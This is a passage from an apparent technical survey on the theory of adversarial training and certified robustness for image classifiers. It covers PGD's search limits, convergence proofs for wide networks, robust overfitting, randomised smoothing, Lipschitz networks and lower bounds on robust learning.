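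The larger difficulty is how training would get from averaging to decoupling. Suppose that every neuron has learned exactly the average of its class, with no bias, and that all examples pull equally hard. The attack moves each positive example by $-rS/\sqrt{kd}$ and each negative one by the opposite amount. For $r$ below $2\sqrt{d/k}$, a positive neuron is on for all the positive examples after the attack, and also for all the negative ones, because the attack moves them towards the positive centres. Ignoring noise, its next step is then proportional to

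$$\Big(\frac1k-\frac r{\sqrt{kd}}\Big)S.$$

Below the critical radius, the bracket is positive, so the average keeps growing, but more slowly than in ordinary training. Above it, the bracket is negative, so the average shrinks. In both cases, training affects all the clusters in a class equally, so a network whose neurons were exact averages would never separate them. Above the critical radius, this network would shrink towards zero, where the loss is $\log2$.

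Real neurons start with slightly different weights, and adversarial training might amplify those differences. When $r$ is above $2\sqrt{d/k}$, the attack is strong enough to switch off an averaged positive neuron for the positive examples. A neuron whose weights align slightly more with one cluster can stay on for that cluster's examples while switching off for the rest of its class, and it would then learn only from that cluster. Ordinary gradient descent does not have this effect because its neurons stay on for the whole class. But the attack also keeps positive neurons on for the negative examples, which push their weights down, and this might shrink a specialised neuron before it can grow.

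The simulation by Li and colleagues described in Section 4 suggests that neurons can specialise despite the attack, but their theorems don't cover adversarial training. None of these three papers proves that adversarial training decouples the clusters or gives a counterexample on which it fails. A proof would need to show, for a specified attack and typical random starting weights, that the differences between neurons grow faster than the attack shrinks the neurons.

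## When does adversarial training converge, and does its robustness carry over to new data?

A general guarantee for adversarial training requires proof that the search for the worst perturbation comes close to the true worst case, that training on the perturbed inputs reaches a low loss, and that the resulting robustness carries over to new inputs. All three are hard to prove for neural networks, but the first is easy for linear classifiers because the worst perturbation has a formula (Section 5).

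### Why the worst perturbation is hard to find

Mądry and colleagues point out that the inner maximisation is non-concave, so a search that keeps moving uphill can stop below the maximum. This can happen with the robust ReLU network from Section 2. Suppose there are ten clusters in 3072 dimensions, and the attacker starts at a positive cluster centre with perturbations of length up to 45 allowed. Only one neuron is on at the centre, so the gradient contains no information about the other nine. PGD with steps of a fixed length moves straight away from the centre until that neuron switches off, at a distance of 27.7. The search stops there because the score and the gradient are both zero. Moving the full distance towards a negative centre would have lowered the score to about $-228$.

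Starting the search from random points doesn't help here. A random move of length 45 typically changes each inner product by about 45, while a neuron that is off needs a change of about 1536 to switch on. Every restart would end with the same loss and miss the worst case, so agreement between restarts (Section 1) can't replace a proof.

A poor search for perturbations can make a network look far more robust than it is. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora (2023) trained a small network in the ordinary way to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. PGD with a Euclidean limit of 2 raised the network's error to only 0.3%. After a small change to the loss that PGD maximises, the same kind of search raised the error to 25.6%.

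A poor search for adversarial examples during training also produces a less robust network. In CIFAR-10 experiments, Mianjy and Arora trained networks with different numbers of PGD steps, limiting perturbations to 8/255 per pixel, and then tested every network with a much stronger 50-step attack.

| PGD steps during training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.5% | 20.1% |
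| 4 | 87.7% | 34.2% |
| 16 | 78.4% | 48.9% |
| 32 | 77.9% | 48.9% |

The two-step result is close to the 20.8% from training with 32 steps at a quarter of the radius, so the short searches probably didn't travel far enough to use the whole radius. Using more than 16 steps made no difference.

### A guarantee for the search

Let $z=yf_\theta(x')$ be the score of a perturbed input $x'$, positive when the network is right. The usual attack maximises $\log(1+e^{-z})$, and Mianjy and Arora replace this with the reflected loss $-\log(1+e^{z})$. With two classes, both losses grow as $z$ falls, so they have the same worst perturbation, but PGD reaches it at different speeds. At $z=10$, the slope is about 0.00005 for the usual loss and almost 1 for the reflected loss, so PGD with the usual loss barely moves on inputs that the network classifies confidently. This would explain the jump from 0.3% to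 25.6%, and why attacks that use only the sign of the gradient did equally well with both losses, since the signs are the same.

Their theorem concerns two-layer networks with the leaky ReLU, $\max(\alpha z,z)$, which has a small slope $\alpha$ where the ReLU is flat. Let $g(z)=1/(1+e^{z})$, the strength with which an example pulls on the weights (Section 2). If a sufficiently damaging perturbation of length at most $r$ exists, then after $T$ steps of size $\eta$, PGD on the reflected loss has found one with

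$$g(z_{\text{worst}})\ \le\ 2\,g(z_{\text{found}})+\frac{4r^2}{\eta T}.$$

When the worst perturbation changes the label, $g(z_{\text{worst}})$ is at least $1/2$. With enough PGD steps, $g(z_{\text{found}})$ is then at least about $1/4$, which means a score of at most $\log 3\approx1.1$. So PGD finds an input on which the network is unsure, though not necessarily one it misclassifies, and this is enough for training. If the average of $g(z_{\text{found}})$ over new inputs falls to 0.01, at most about 4% of them can have a damaging perturbation of the required kind.

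Mianjy and Arora combine this with a proof that training drives the average down if a linear classifier separates the data with a margin $\gamma$ larger than $r$. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/((\gamma-r)^2\varepsilon^2)$ training steps, and the result holds for any network width and any bounded starting weights. It also covers new inputs, so they prove all three parts for this kind of data.

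However, "sufficiently damaging" turns out to be a strong condition. After rescaling the hidden weights to total length 1, the perturbation must push the score below $-\beta$, where

$$\beta\ \ge\ 2(1-\alpha)\,rK$$

and $K$ is a bound on how fast the score can change per unit of distance. A perturbation of length $r$ can lower the score by at most $rK$. If $\alpha$ is below $1/2$, no correctly classified input can fall as far as $-\beta$, and the theorem's robust error counts only inputs that the network gets wrong without any attack. Mianjy and Arora note that shrinking the output coefficients allows any positive $\beta$, but this shrinks $rK$ by the same factor. The guarantee is therefore informative only for activations that are fairly close to linear. They acknowledge that, apart from the linear case $\alpha=1$, they can't prove ordinary robustness, with $\beta=0$.

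The margin condition also limits what we can conclude from the theorem about gradient descent. On the cluster data of Section 2, ignoring noise, the best linear margin is $\sqrt{d/k}$, which equals the critical radius of the averaging network, so the theorem covers only radii at which feature averaging does no harm.

With more than two classes, it isn't clear which wrong class the reflected attack should target. Mianjy and Arora chose the most likely one, a choice that can fail even for a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, the reflected loss made almost no difference to the trained networks.

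### Convergence in very wide networks

Most convergence proofs for ordinary data rely on extremely wide networks. In a network $\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_s a_s\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_s,x\rangle)$ with $a_s=\pm1$ and inputs of length 1, moving every weight vector by $C/\sqrt m$ can change the score by up to $C$, because the small changes from all $m$ neurons add up. Each weight vector hardly changes direction, so the score is close to linear in the weights. The logistic loss is then almost convex in the weights, and gradient descent on such a loss is well understood. This is called the neural tangent kernel regime (Section 6), or lazy training.

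Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, extended this to adversarial training by treating the attack as an opponent who chooses a new loss at every step. Let $L_t$ be the loss on the perturbed inputs chosen at step $t$, and $W^*$ any fixed network near the starting weights. For convex losses, a standard result about gradient descent gives

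$$\frac1T\sum_t L_t(W_t)\ \le\ \frac1T\sum_t L_t(W^*)+\varepsilon\ \le\ L_{\text{worst}}(W^*)+\varepsilon.$$

The second inequality holds because perturbations chosen against $W_t$ can't raise the loss of $W^*$ above its worst-case loss. So at some point in training, the loss under the training attack is nearly as low as the worst-case loss of the best network nearby.

The left side of this comparison covers only the perturbations that the training attack finds, while the right side covers all perturbations. The proof works for any attack, even one that leaves the inputs unchanged, in which case the theorem is about ordinary training. The theorem therefore can't rule out a network with an error of 0.3% under one search for perturbations and 25.6% under another.

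The bound is also useful only if a robust network exists near the starting weights. Gao and colleagues assume this in their main result for two-layer networks. For deep ReLU networks with $H$ layers, their convergence theorem requires a width of order $R^9H^{16}/\varepsilon^7$, where $R$ measures how far the weights may move, and a training step that pulls the weights back whenever they move too far. With $H=3$, $R=1$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and constants of 1, the width is about $4\times10^{14}$. They also proved that a robust network exists for the squared ReLU, but the width in that proof grows exponentially with the input dimension.

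Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, removed the exponential dependence on dimension for two-layer ReLU networks. They scale inputs to length 1 and assume that any two training inputs are at least $\delta$ apart, which is more than twice the attack radius $r$. The required width is then polynomial in $d$ and in

$$\Big(\frac n\varepsilon\Big)^{1/\gamma},\qquad \gamma=\delta(\delta-2r).$$

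The number of steps is also polynomial in the second quantity. Here $\gamma$ measures separation between examples, not a linear margin. For random inputs $\delta$ is about 1.2, which is large enough for the usual radii, but one close pair can make the bound useless. With $r=0.05$ and $\delta=0.5$, the exponent $1/\gamma$ is 5, so 50,000 examples and $\varepsilon=0.1$ give $(50{,}000/0.1)^5\approx3\times10^{28}$. At $\delta=0.2$ the exponent is 50. Zhang and colleagues looked at 500 CIFAR-10 images and concluded that only a very small fraction lie too close to another image, and that these could be left out.

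The comparison network is roughly $\sum_i y_i\,q(\langle x_i,x\rangle)$, where $q$ is a polynomial close to 1 for inputs near $x_i$ and close to 0 elsewhere. It memorises the label of each training example and applies it to nearby inputs. The theorem makes no assumption about how the labels relate to the inputs, so it holds even if the labels are random. A low robust training loss of this kind therefore can't by itself imply anything about new data.

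Outside this regime there are measurements but few proofs. Feng and Paudice tracked the sharpness of the loss (its largest curvature with respect to the weights) while holding the adversarial examples fixed. In ordinary training with step size $\eta$, sharpness rises and then hovers around $2/\eta$. In adversarial training it rose, then oscillated and fell well below that level, across several architectures, datasets and attacks. They reproduced the effect in a small mathematical model but did not prove it for networks. The difference suggests that proofs about ordinary training won't simply carry over to adversarial training.

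### Does lazy training itself leave a network fragile?

Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, argue that this approach searches for robust networks in a region that contains none. They consider the network above with standard Gaussian starting weights and inputs of length 1, and allow each weight vector to move by at most $C_0/\sqrt m$. With high probability, every network in this region has a robust error of at least 90% at a radius of about $1/\sqrt d$, whatever the data distribution, and an attack that takes a single gradient step is enough to cause it.

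As in random networks (Section 3), the gradient at the start of training is so large relative to the score that a small change to the input can flip the score's sign. Training within the region changes the gradient and the score too little to prevent this. The theorem covers every network in the region, so it also applies to adversarial training that stays there. In the experiments, robust accuracy rose as the weights were allowed to move further.

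The theorem requires a width between about $d^{2.4}$ and $\exp(d^{0.24})$. If the constants are 1, no width meets this requirement until $d$ reaches about 3 million, so for ordinary image sizes the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

It is unclear whether the result of Wang and colleagues contradicts Gao and colleagues' assumption that a robust network exists nearby, though Wang and colleagues suggest it may. (This is a different Wang from the one cited for the margin rates in Section 5.) In Gao and colleagues' two-layer network, the neurons start in pairs with equal weights and opposite output coefficients, so the score and its gradient are exactly zero for every input. This pairing removes the large starting gradient on which Wang and colleagues' proof depends, although they list it among the differences that might be unimportant. Gao and colleagues also let the distance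 $R$ depend on the data, and $R$ may be much larger than a constant.

The objection doesn't apply to Zhang and colleagues' result either, because they scale their network differently. Their output coefficients are $\pm m^{-1/3}$ and their starting weights have variance $1/m$, so the random part of the score has size about $m^{-1/3}$ and its gradient about $\sqrt d/m^{1/3}$. Both shrink toward zero as the network gets wider, while training can still change the score by a constant or more. They also prove directly that a network in their region withstands every allowed perturbation of the training examples. *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes* (2022) supports this reading, since it attributes an extra loss of robustness in lazy training specifically to large random starting weights.

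Wang and colleagues therefore showed that lazy training fails at one standard scale of the starting weights, but not that it always fails. The more serious weakness of both convergence proofs is that they bound the loss only on the training set and only under the attack used in training.

### Robust overfitting

In practice, robustness on the training set often doesn't carry over to new data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10 with perturbations limited to 8/255 per pixel. The robust error on test images reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after they first lowered the step size. It had risen to 51.4% by the end of training, although the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. When the limit was instead 128/255 in Euclidean norm, stopping early lowered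 the robust test error from 31.1% to 28.4%.

These are 2020 figures, but they changed how researchers judge new methods. With early stopping alone, plain adversarial training matched TRADES, a more elaborate method with a reported error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping could match almost all the gains from newer algorithms.

In principle, the gap between robust accuracy on the training set and on new inputs can be nearly 100 percentage points on the cluster data. With ten clusters in 3072 dimensions, any two inputs are typically at least 78 apart. A wide enough ReLU network can approximate a function that gives the correct label within a distance of 20 of each training example and matches the averaging network everywhere else. This network has nearly perfect clean accuracy and resists every perturbation of length up to 20 on the training set. But new inputs are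 too far from the training examples to benefit, so its robust accuracy on them is close to zero, like the averaging network's. Measuring clean test accuracy and robust training accuracy would not reveal this problem.

More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, refer to recent work that analyses this combination of clean generalisation and robust overfitting in terms of what a network can represent and the phases it passes through in training. Their own result concerns noisy labels. Let $\sigma^2$ be the part of the squared error that no predictor can avoid, $\hat R_0$ the clean training loss and $L$ a bound on how fast the predictor's output changes. The robust loss on new data then exceeds the robust training loss by at least

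$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{\hat R_0}+Lr\big)^2.$$

For example, if a random 5% of the labels are wrong, $\sigma^2$ is 0.19. A predictor with a clean training loss of 0.01 and $Lr=0.1$ then has a gap of at least 0.15. This gap is an obstacle to any guarantee for training that continues until it fits noisy labels. But the bound is largest at $r=0$, where it describes ordinary overfitting, so it doesn't explain why adversarial training overfits more.

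### Stability and early stopping

Stability arguments come closer to an explanation. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the trained model, and a stable algorithm has nearly the same average loss on new data as on its training set. To measure stability, we compare two training runs that make the same random choices but differ in one example, and track the distance $\Delta_t$ between their weights after $t$ steps. In ordinary training on a smooth loss with $n$ training examples, the two runs stay identical until they reach the example that differs, which comes up on average once every $n$ steps.

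Adversarial training lacks this smoothness because the worst perturbation can jump. In a linear classifier under the max norm, the sign of a weight sets the direction of the attack on that coordinate, so two runs with weights of 0.001 and $-0.001$ train on inputs that differ there by twice the radius. An appendix to *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark for robustness, contains a bound for this situation of the form

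$$\Delta_{t+1}\ \le\ (1+\eta b)\,\Delta_t+c,$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $b$ measures the smoothness of the loss and $c$ allows for the jumps. The constant $c$ enters at every step, including those on examples that both runs share. Its contribution grows with the number of steps, and collecting more data doesn't reduce it.

In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025) proved a bound on the generalisation error for convex losses. The bound grows with both the perturbation strength and the number of steps. They studied a network of computers that train together, but note that the result also holds for a single computer. Their experiments with logistic regression agree with the bound.

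This fits the success of early stopping. However, a growing upper bound doesn't prove that the error grows, and a neural network's loss isn't convex.

Li and Telgarsky (2023), in *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error*, proved that a wide two-layer ReLU network, trained adversarially near its starting weights and stopped early, can come arbitrarily close to the lowest adversarial loss that any function achieves on new data. The result holds for almost any data distribution, including ones with noisy labels. Their bound on the gap between the loss on training data and on new data shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of training examples, and grows with the distance the weights have moved, which is why they need to stop early. The proof assumes that the attack always finds the worst perturbation.

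A nearly optimal adversarial loss doesn't guarantee a nearly optimal robust error. Suppose the inputs are $-1$ and $1$ with opposite labels, and an attacker can turn either into the other. Always giving the same answer achieves the best possible robust error, 50%. A function with the values $-0.001$ and $0.001$ has almost the same adversarial loss, but the attacker can fool it every time. Li and Telgarsky show that choosing a suitable cut-off for the function's output, instead of zero, removes this problem. Even then, guaranteeing a robust error within 10 percentage points of the best requires a logistic loss within about 0.007 of its minimum.

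On cluster data, their theorem comes close to the separation result sought in Section 1. At a radius of 20 with ten clusters, a robust network exists and the averaging network fails, so adversarial training that approaches the lowest loss would clearly beat gradient descent. A full proof would still need an efficient attack and polynomial bounds on the width, the number of examples and the number of steps for this family. Such bounds can't hold for every family. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the tangent kernel of their network isn't robust on sparse coding data (Section 6), so a network that stays near its starting weights would presumably have to be impractically wide.

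### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

Jacob Clarysse, Julia Hörrmann and Fanny Yang proved in 2022 that adversarial training can produce a less robust classifier than ordinary training when there are few examples. A rough calculation for a linear classifier shows how this can happen. Let the first coordinate of each input be $6y$, where $y=\pm1$ is the label, and let the other 10,000 coordinates be standard Gaussian noise. The attacker can change only the first coordinate, by up to 3. A classifier that used only this coordinate would always be right, even under attack.

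With only 100 training examples, however, the noise also separates the classes. The noise vectors are nearly perpendicular and about 100 long. If $w_1$ is the weight on the first coordinate and $b$ is the length of the weight vector on the rest, the best use of the noise adds $100b/\sqrt{100}=10b$ to the score of every training example. Both kinds of training maximise the margin for a fixed total length $w_1^2+b^2$:

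- Ordinary training maximises $6w_1+10b$, which gives $w_1=0.6b$.
- Adversarial training at radius 3 maximises $3w_1+10b$, which gives $w_1=0.3b$.

On a new input, the noise adds only a random amount with standard deviation $b$. Under attack, the first coordinate contributes $3w_1$, which is $1.8b$ after ordinary training and $0.9b$ after adversarial training. The robust error is therefore about 4% for ordinary training and 18% for adversarial training. The attack weakens the real signal in the training inputs but not the noise, so the classifier relies more on the noise. At a training radius of 6 or more, the classifier gives the signal no weight and does no better than chance on new inputs.

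With 1,600 examples, both errors fall below 0.1%. A Euclidean attack wouldn't have this effect on a linear classifier, because it doesn't change the direction that training approaches (Section 5). Any general guarantee for adversarial training therefore has to require enough examples relative to the dimension, or exclude attacks that mainly remove the signal. Li and Li's theorem on patch data, for instance, assumes polynomially many examples.

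### The weakest link in realistic networks

For realistic networks, no theorem covers the search for adversarial examples, the convergence of training, or the step from training data to new data. The last is the weakest, while the first two seem to work fairly well in practice. Adding more PGD steps soon stops making a difference, and Zhang and colleagues cite the observation that adversarial training of wide networks reliably reaches a low robust training loss. But in the experiments of Rice and colleagues, the network at its best still failed on 43% of test images, and it got worse on them as it improved further on the training set. A better attack or a faster optimiser wouldn't close that gap. A proof that robustness carries over would need an assumption about real images that links robustness at the training examples to robustness at other images, and nobody has yet found one that is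 both realistic and strong enough.

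## Can methods other than adversarial training carry a general guarantee?

Certified defences, often called "provably robust", come with proofs about the predictions of an already trained classifier, not about the training process. Learning theory comes closer to a general guarantee for training, because it offers a robust learner for a very wide range of problems, though nobody could run it on a neural network. Other results limit what any algorithm can achieve, and they differ in how far they rule out a separation result on structured data.

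### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies an input by a vote. It makes many copies of the input, adds Gaussian noise to each, runs an ordinary base classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out how far an attacker has to move the input to change the winner. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each coordinate, $p_A$ the winner's share of the votes and $p_B$ the runner-up's. No perturbation of Euclidean length below

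$$R=\frac\sigma2\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

changes the answer, where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability $p$. For example, if $\sigma=0.5$ and the vote is 99% to 1%, then $R=0.5\times2.33=1.16$. If the vote is 90% to 10%, $R$ is 0.64.

With two classes, the proof asks which base classifier would lose the most votes when the attacker shifts the cloud of noisy copies by $\delta$. The answer is a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its vote share drops from $p_A$ to

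$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|}\sigma\Big),$$

which stays above one half as long as $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. Every other base classifier loses fewer votes, so the radius holds for any network, however large. It is also the best possible radius for someone who knows only the vote shares.

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimated them from 100,000 noisy copies of each input, accepting a 0.1% chance of a wrong certificate. Even if all the copies agree, the true share could be slightly below 1, which limits the certified radius to about $3.8\sigma$. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Their best classifiers were certifiably right on 49% of test photographs at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. For scale, a perturbation of length 1 could change a thousand pixel values by 8 out of 255.

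### Interval bounds and Lipschitz networks

Interval bound propagation covers attacks that change each pixel by a limited amount. It replaces each pixel by the range of values the attacker could give it, then computes a range for each neuron, layer by layer. If a layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix $W$ and adds $b$, the centre $\mu$ and half-width $r$ of the ranges become

$$\mu'=W\mu+b,\qquad r'=|W|\,r,$$

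where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU simply applies to both ends of a range. If the correct class still has the highest score in the worst case these ranges allow, no permitted attack can change the answer.

The ranges are often too wide because the method treats neurons as independent even when they share inputs. Suppose two neurons compute $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1-x_2$, both stay active, and the next layer adds them to get $2x_1$. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the sum can change by at most 0.2. The method bounds the change in each neuron by 0.2, then adds these bounds to get 0.4 for the sum.

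Training can minimise the loss computed from these ranges. This loss is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low value rules out successful attacks on the training inputs. PGD provides only a lower bound. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bounds are at the core of all recent state-of-the-art certified training.

Lipschitz networks limit how fast the score can change as the input changes. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, an input with score $s$ keeps its label under every perturbation shorter than $|s|/L$. When $L is known, computing this radius takes only one pass through the network. For Euclidean perturbations, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes Lipschitz networks and smoothing as the current state of the art.

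The certified accuracies are still low. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the 2025 network BRONet has a clean accuracy of 41.2%. Its certified accuracy is 29.0% at a radius of 36/255 (0.14) and 12.1% at 108/255 (0.42). *LipNeXt* (2026) reports better results with a new family of networks, but on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255, an older network, AOL, still has the higher certified accuracy, at 49.0%. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 2 out of 255.

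### What a certificate leaves open

Smoothing a linear classifier shows most clearly why a certificate doesn't answer the question about training. Suppose the input is at distance $m$ from the boundary. A noisy copy lands on the correct side with probability $\Phi(m/\sigma)$, so the certified radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\Phi(m/\sigma)\big)=m.$$

Cohen and colleagues prove this for any noise level, and also prove that the smoothed classifier gives the same answers as the original. Smoothing therefore doesn't make the linear classifier more robust. If training left the boundary too close to the input, the certified radius will be accurate but small.

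Smoothing can change a non-linear classifier for the better, for instance by outvoting a thin sliver of wrong answers near an input. It does little for the averaging network from Section 2, which has a nearly flat boundary. The table compares that network with two others on the cluster data, for an attack that starts at a positive cluster centre, with $d=3072$ and ten clusters. The third network scores an input by

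$$\max_{j\in J_+}\langle\mu_j,x\rangle-\max_{j\in J_-}\langle\mu_j,x\rangle.$$

| Network | Critical radius | Radius certified by the Lipschitz constant | Radius certified by smoothing, $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.2 |
| One ReLU neuron per cluster, with biases | 27.7 | 8.8 | 27.5 |
| Difference of two maxima | 39.2 | 39.2 | 35 |

The smoothing column assumes exact vote shares and applies to the smoothed version of each network. The Lipschitz certificate ranks the first two networks in the wrong order. The decoupled ReLU network is sensitive to all ten clusters only when an input activates every neuron, which never happens near the data, but its global Lipschitz constant must account for such inputs. A small certificate can therefore mean either that the network is fragile or that the bound is loose.

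*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on these networks, separates the design problem of building a network with a known Lipschitz constant from the training problem of giving it large margins. *LipNeXt* gives an example of the training problem. Scaling its networks up further with extra data kept improving clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy.

A learning guarantee would have to show that training produces large certified radii on new inputs. For smoothing, this depends on accuracy under noise. If training provably reaches an average error of $\eta$ on noisy copies of new inputs, then at most a fraction $\eta/q$ of the inputs have an error rate above $q$ under noise, and the rest have a certified radius of at least $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1-q)$.

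On the cluster data with $\sigma=10$, the decoupled network has a noisy error of about 0.3%. With $q=3\%$, at least 90% of inputs have a radius of 18.8 or more, above the averaging network's 17.5. The averaging network has a noisy error of about 4%, so separating the clusters reduces the error on inputs with this much noise, an advantage it doesn't have on clean data. This doesn't prove that gradient descent trained on such noisy inputs will separate the clusters. The averaging theorem of Li and colleagues doesn't settle the question, because it assumes noise with a standard deviation of 1.

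Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy images, and they describe smoothing as a way to reduce robust classification to ordinary supervised learning. A proof that the trained classifier has low error on noisy inputs, for a specific family of distributions, would give a real guarantee with the same examples and polynomial time. The method would still fail the second test from Section 1, because the final classifier is a vote over many runs of the network. Lipschitz and interval-bound training would similarly need a proof that gradient descent reaches a large margin, or a low upper bound on the loss, on unseen inputs.

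### A robust learner for almost any class

Learning theory studies what is possible for a whole class of classifiers, such as all networks of a given shape. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. In ordinary learning, if a class has finite VC dimension, then with enough examples the member that makes the fewest training errors is nearly the best in the class, whatever the distribution.

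A proper learner must return a member of the class being learned, while an improper learner may return any classifier. In *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved that there is a class with VC dimension at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly, even when some member is perfectly robust.

The construction starts with $3m$ points that are far apart. Every classifier in the class labels all of them $+1$, but for each of $m$ points, it labels a nearby spot $-1$. No two classifiers share such a flaw. The data come from only $2m$ of the points, and the learner doesn't know which. One classifier has all its flaws next to the $m$ unused points, so it is perfectly robust on the data.

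After seeing $m$ examples, a proper learner can avoid flaws next to those points, but it has to guess which of the remaining points matter. With probability at least $1/7$, its robust error is above $1/8$. Always answering $+1$ would be perfectly robust, but that classifier isn't in the class, so a proper learner can't choose it. Montasser and colleagues combine such classes for every $m$, so that no number of examples is enough for a proper learner.

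They also proved that an improper learner succeeds for every class of finite VC dimension and every kind of perturbation. When a perfectly robust member exists, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

1. Take every small subset of the training examples, with a size proportional to the VC dimension $v$. For each subset, find a member of the class that withstands every allowed perturbation of those examples.
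2. Add all the allowed perturbations of all the training examples to the training set. This set may be infinite, but many of its points are equivalent, because the same candidates from step 1 get them right. Keep one point of each kind.
3. Combine the candidates by boosting. Each round puts more weight on the points that earlier choices got wrong, then picks a candidate that is right on more than two thirds of the total weight. After enough rounds, a majority vote is right on every point.
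4. Keep only a small number of the votes, chosen so that the majority is still right everywhere.

The resulting vote is robust on the whole training set. It depends on only a few training examples, because each remaining candidate came from a small subset. It can therefore memorise little of the data, so its robustness carries over to new inputs. Reaching a robust error of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $vv^*/\varepsilon$ examples, ignoring logarithms. Here $v^*$ measures how much points differ in the labels the classifiers give them. It is of order $v$ for linear classifiers but can be exponential in $v$ for other classes.

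This is about as general as a guarantee can be, but the algorithm isn't a practical way to train networks. It needs on the order of $n^v$ searches for a robust classifier, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $v$ is the VC dimension, and $n^{vv^*}$ time and memory for the boosting. A network that can represent every linear classifier on 3072 inputs has a VC dimension of at least 3073, so 10,000 examples would require around $10^{12{,}000}$ searches. Each search must also find a network with no robust errors on its subset, and adversarial training is used for this same problem without a guarantee of solving it. The algorithm passes the first test from Section 1 and fails the other two.

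Montasser and colleagues say that their rule might not be practical and give this as a reason to study ensembles. They leave open whether a polynomial number of searches could be enough, and whether any interesting class of neural networks needs an improper learner at all. On the cluster data, the grouping method from Section 4 works and is a proper learner, because it returns a two-layer ReLU network. The negative theorem therefore rules out a guarantee for proper learners that covers all classes and distributions, but it does not rule out a separation result on clusters.

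### How many examples any algorithm needs

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved the sample-size result from Section 1. In its model, an input is $y\theta$ plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. The label is $y=\pm1$, and the unknown vector $\theta$ has length about $\sqrt d$. The attacker can change each coordinate by $\epsilon$.

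A numerical example shows why robustness takes more data. Let $d=10{,}000$, let every coordinate of $\theta$ be $\pm1$, and let $\sigma=5$. A learner with one example $(x,y)$ can use $yx$ as the weight vector of a linear classifier. The score on a new input averages about 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But its weights are mostly noise, with an average absolute value of about 4. An attacker who changes every input coordinate by 0.25 can lower the score by about 10,200, which reduces the accuracy to around one half.

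If the learner averages 100 examples instead, the noise in each weight shrinks from 5 to 0.5. The same attack then lowers the score by only about 2,500, and the classifier withstands it almost every time.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this need for extra examples when $\sigma$ is of order $d^{1/4}$. With fewer than order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d/\log d$ examples, every learner has an expected robust error of almost one half. Averaging succeeds with order $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ examples, so the lower bound is nearly exact. The proof needs only one fixed perturbation per class, so the attacker doesn't have to look at the trained classifier.

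The number of examples needed for robustness depends strongly on the data. In a second model, every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$, and a linear classifier needs at least order $\epsilon^2d$ examples to be robust, ignoring logarithmic factors. For the largest perturbations the theorem covers, this is again of order $\sqrt d$. But a learner that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of the two values needs only one example, because rounding removes small perturbations. Schmidt and colleagues argue that this is partly why MNIST, where most pixels are almost fully black or white, was much easier to defend than CIFAR-10.

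Unlike the negative result for proper learners, this limit applies to a simple, structured distribution and to every algorithm. It rules out any theorem that guarantees robustness from only as much data as good clean accuracy requires. The limit still allows a separation result, because both algorithms then get the same examples and the theorem can assume any polynomial number of them. Bubeck and colleagues point out that order $d$ examples would be enough for a robust learner in the Gaussian model if computing time didn't matter.

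### Tasks that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly

Section 1 described a task from Bubeck and colleagues that is easy to learn without robustness but seems to have no efficient robust learner. The inputs look Gaussian in almost every direction. The two classes differ clearly only within a hidden subspace of a few dimensions, and even there their means, variances and many higher moments match those of a Gaussian. An algorithm that uses only approximate averages over the data therefore gets almost no information about where the subspace is.

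An extra coordinate, which is 0 for one class and a small number $\rho$ for the other, makes ordinary learning easy. A linear classifier can use this difference, but an attacker who can move an input by more than $\rho$ can erase it. A robust classifier therefore has to find the hidden subspace.

*Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, by Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, describes a similar construction from cryptography that doesn't limit how the algorithm uses its data. The construction is due to Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn. Inputs from one class are a 0 followed by the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program whose output no efficient test can tell from random bits without a secret key. Inputs from the other class are a 1 followed by truly random bits. The first bit reveals the class, but an attacker can set it to 0. The learner would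 then have to break the generator to classify the input, though someone with the key can still classify it.

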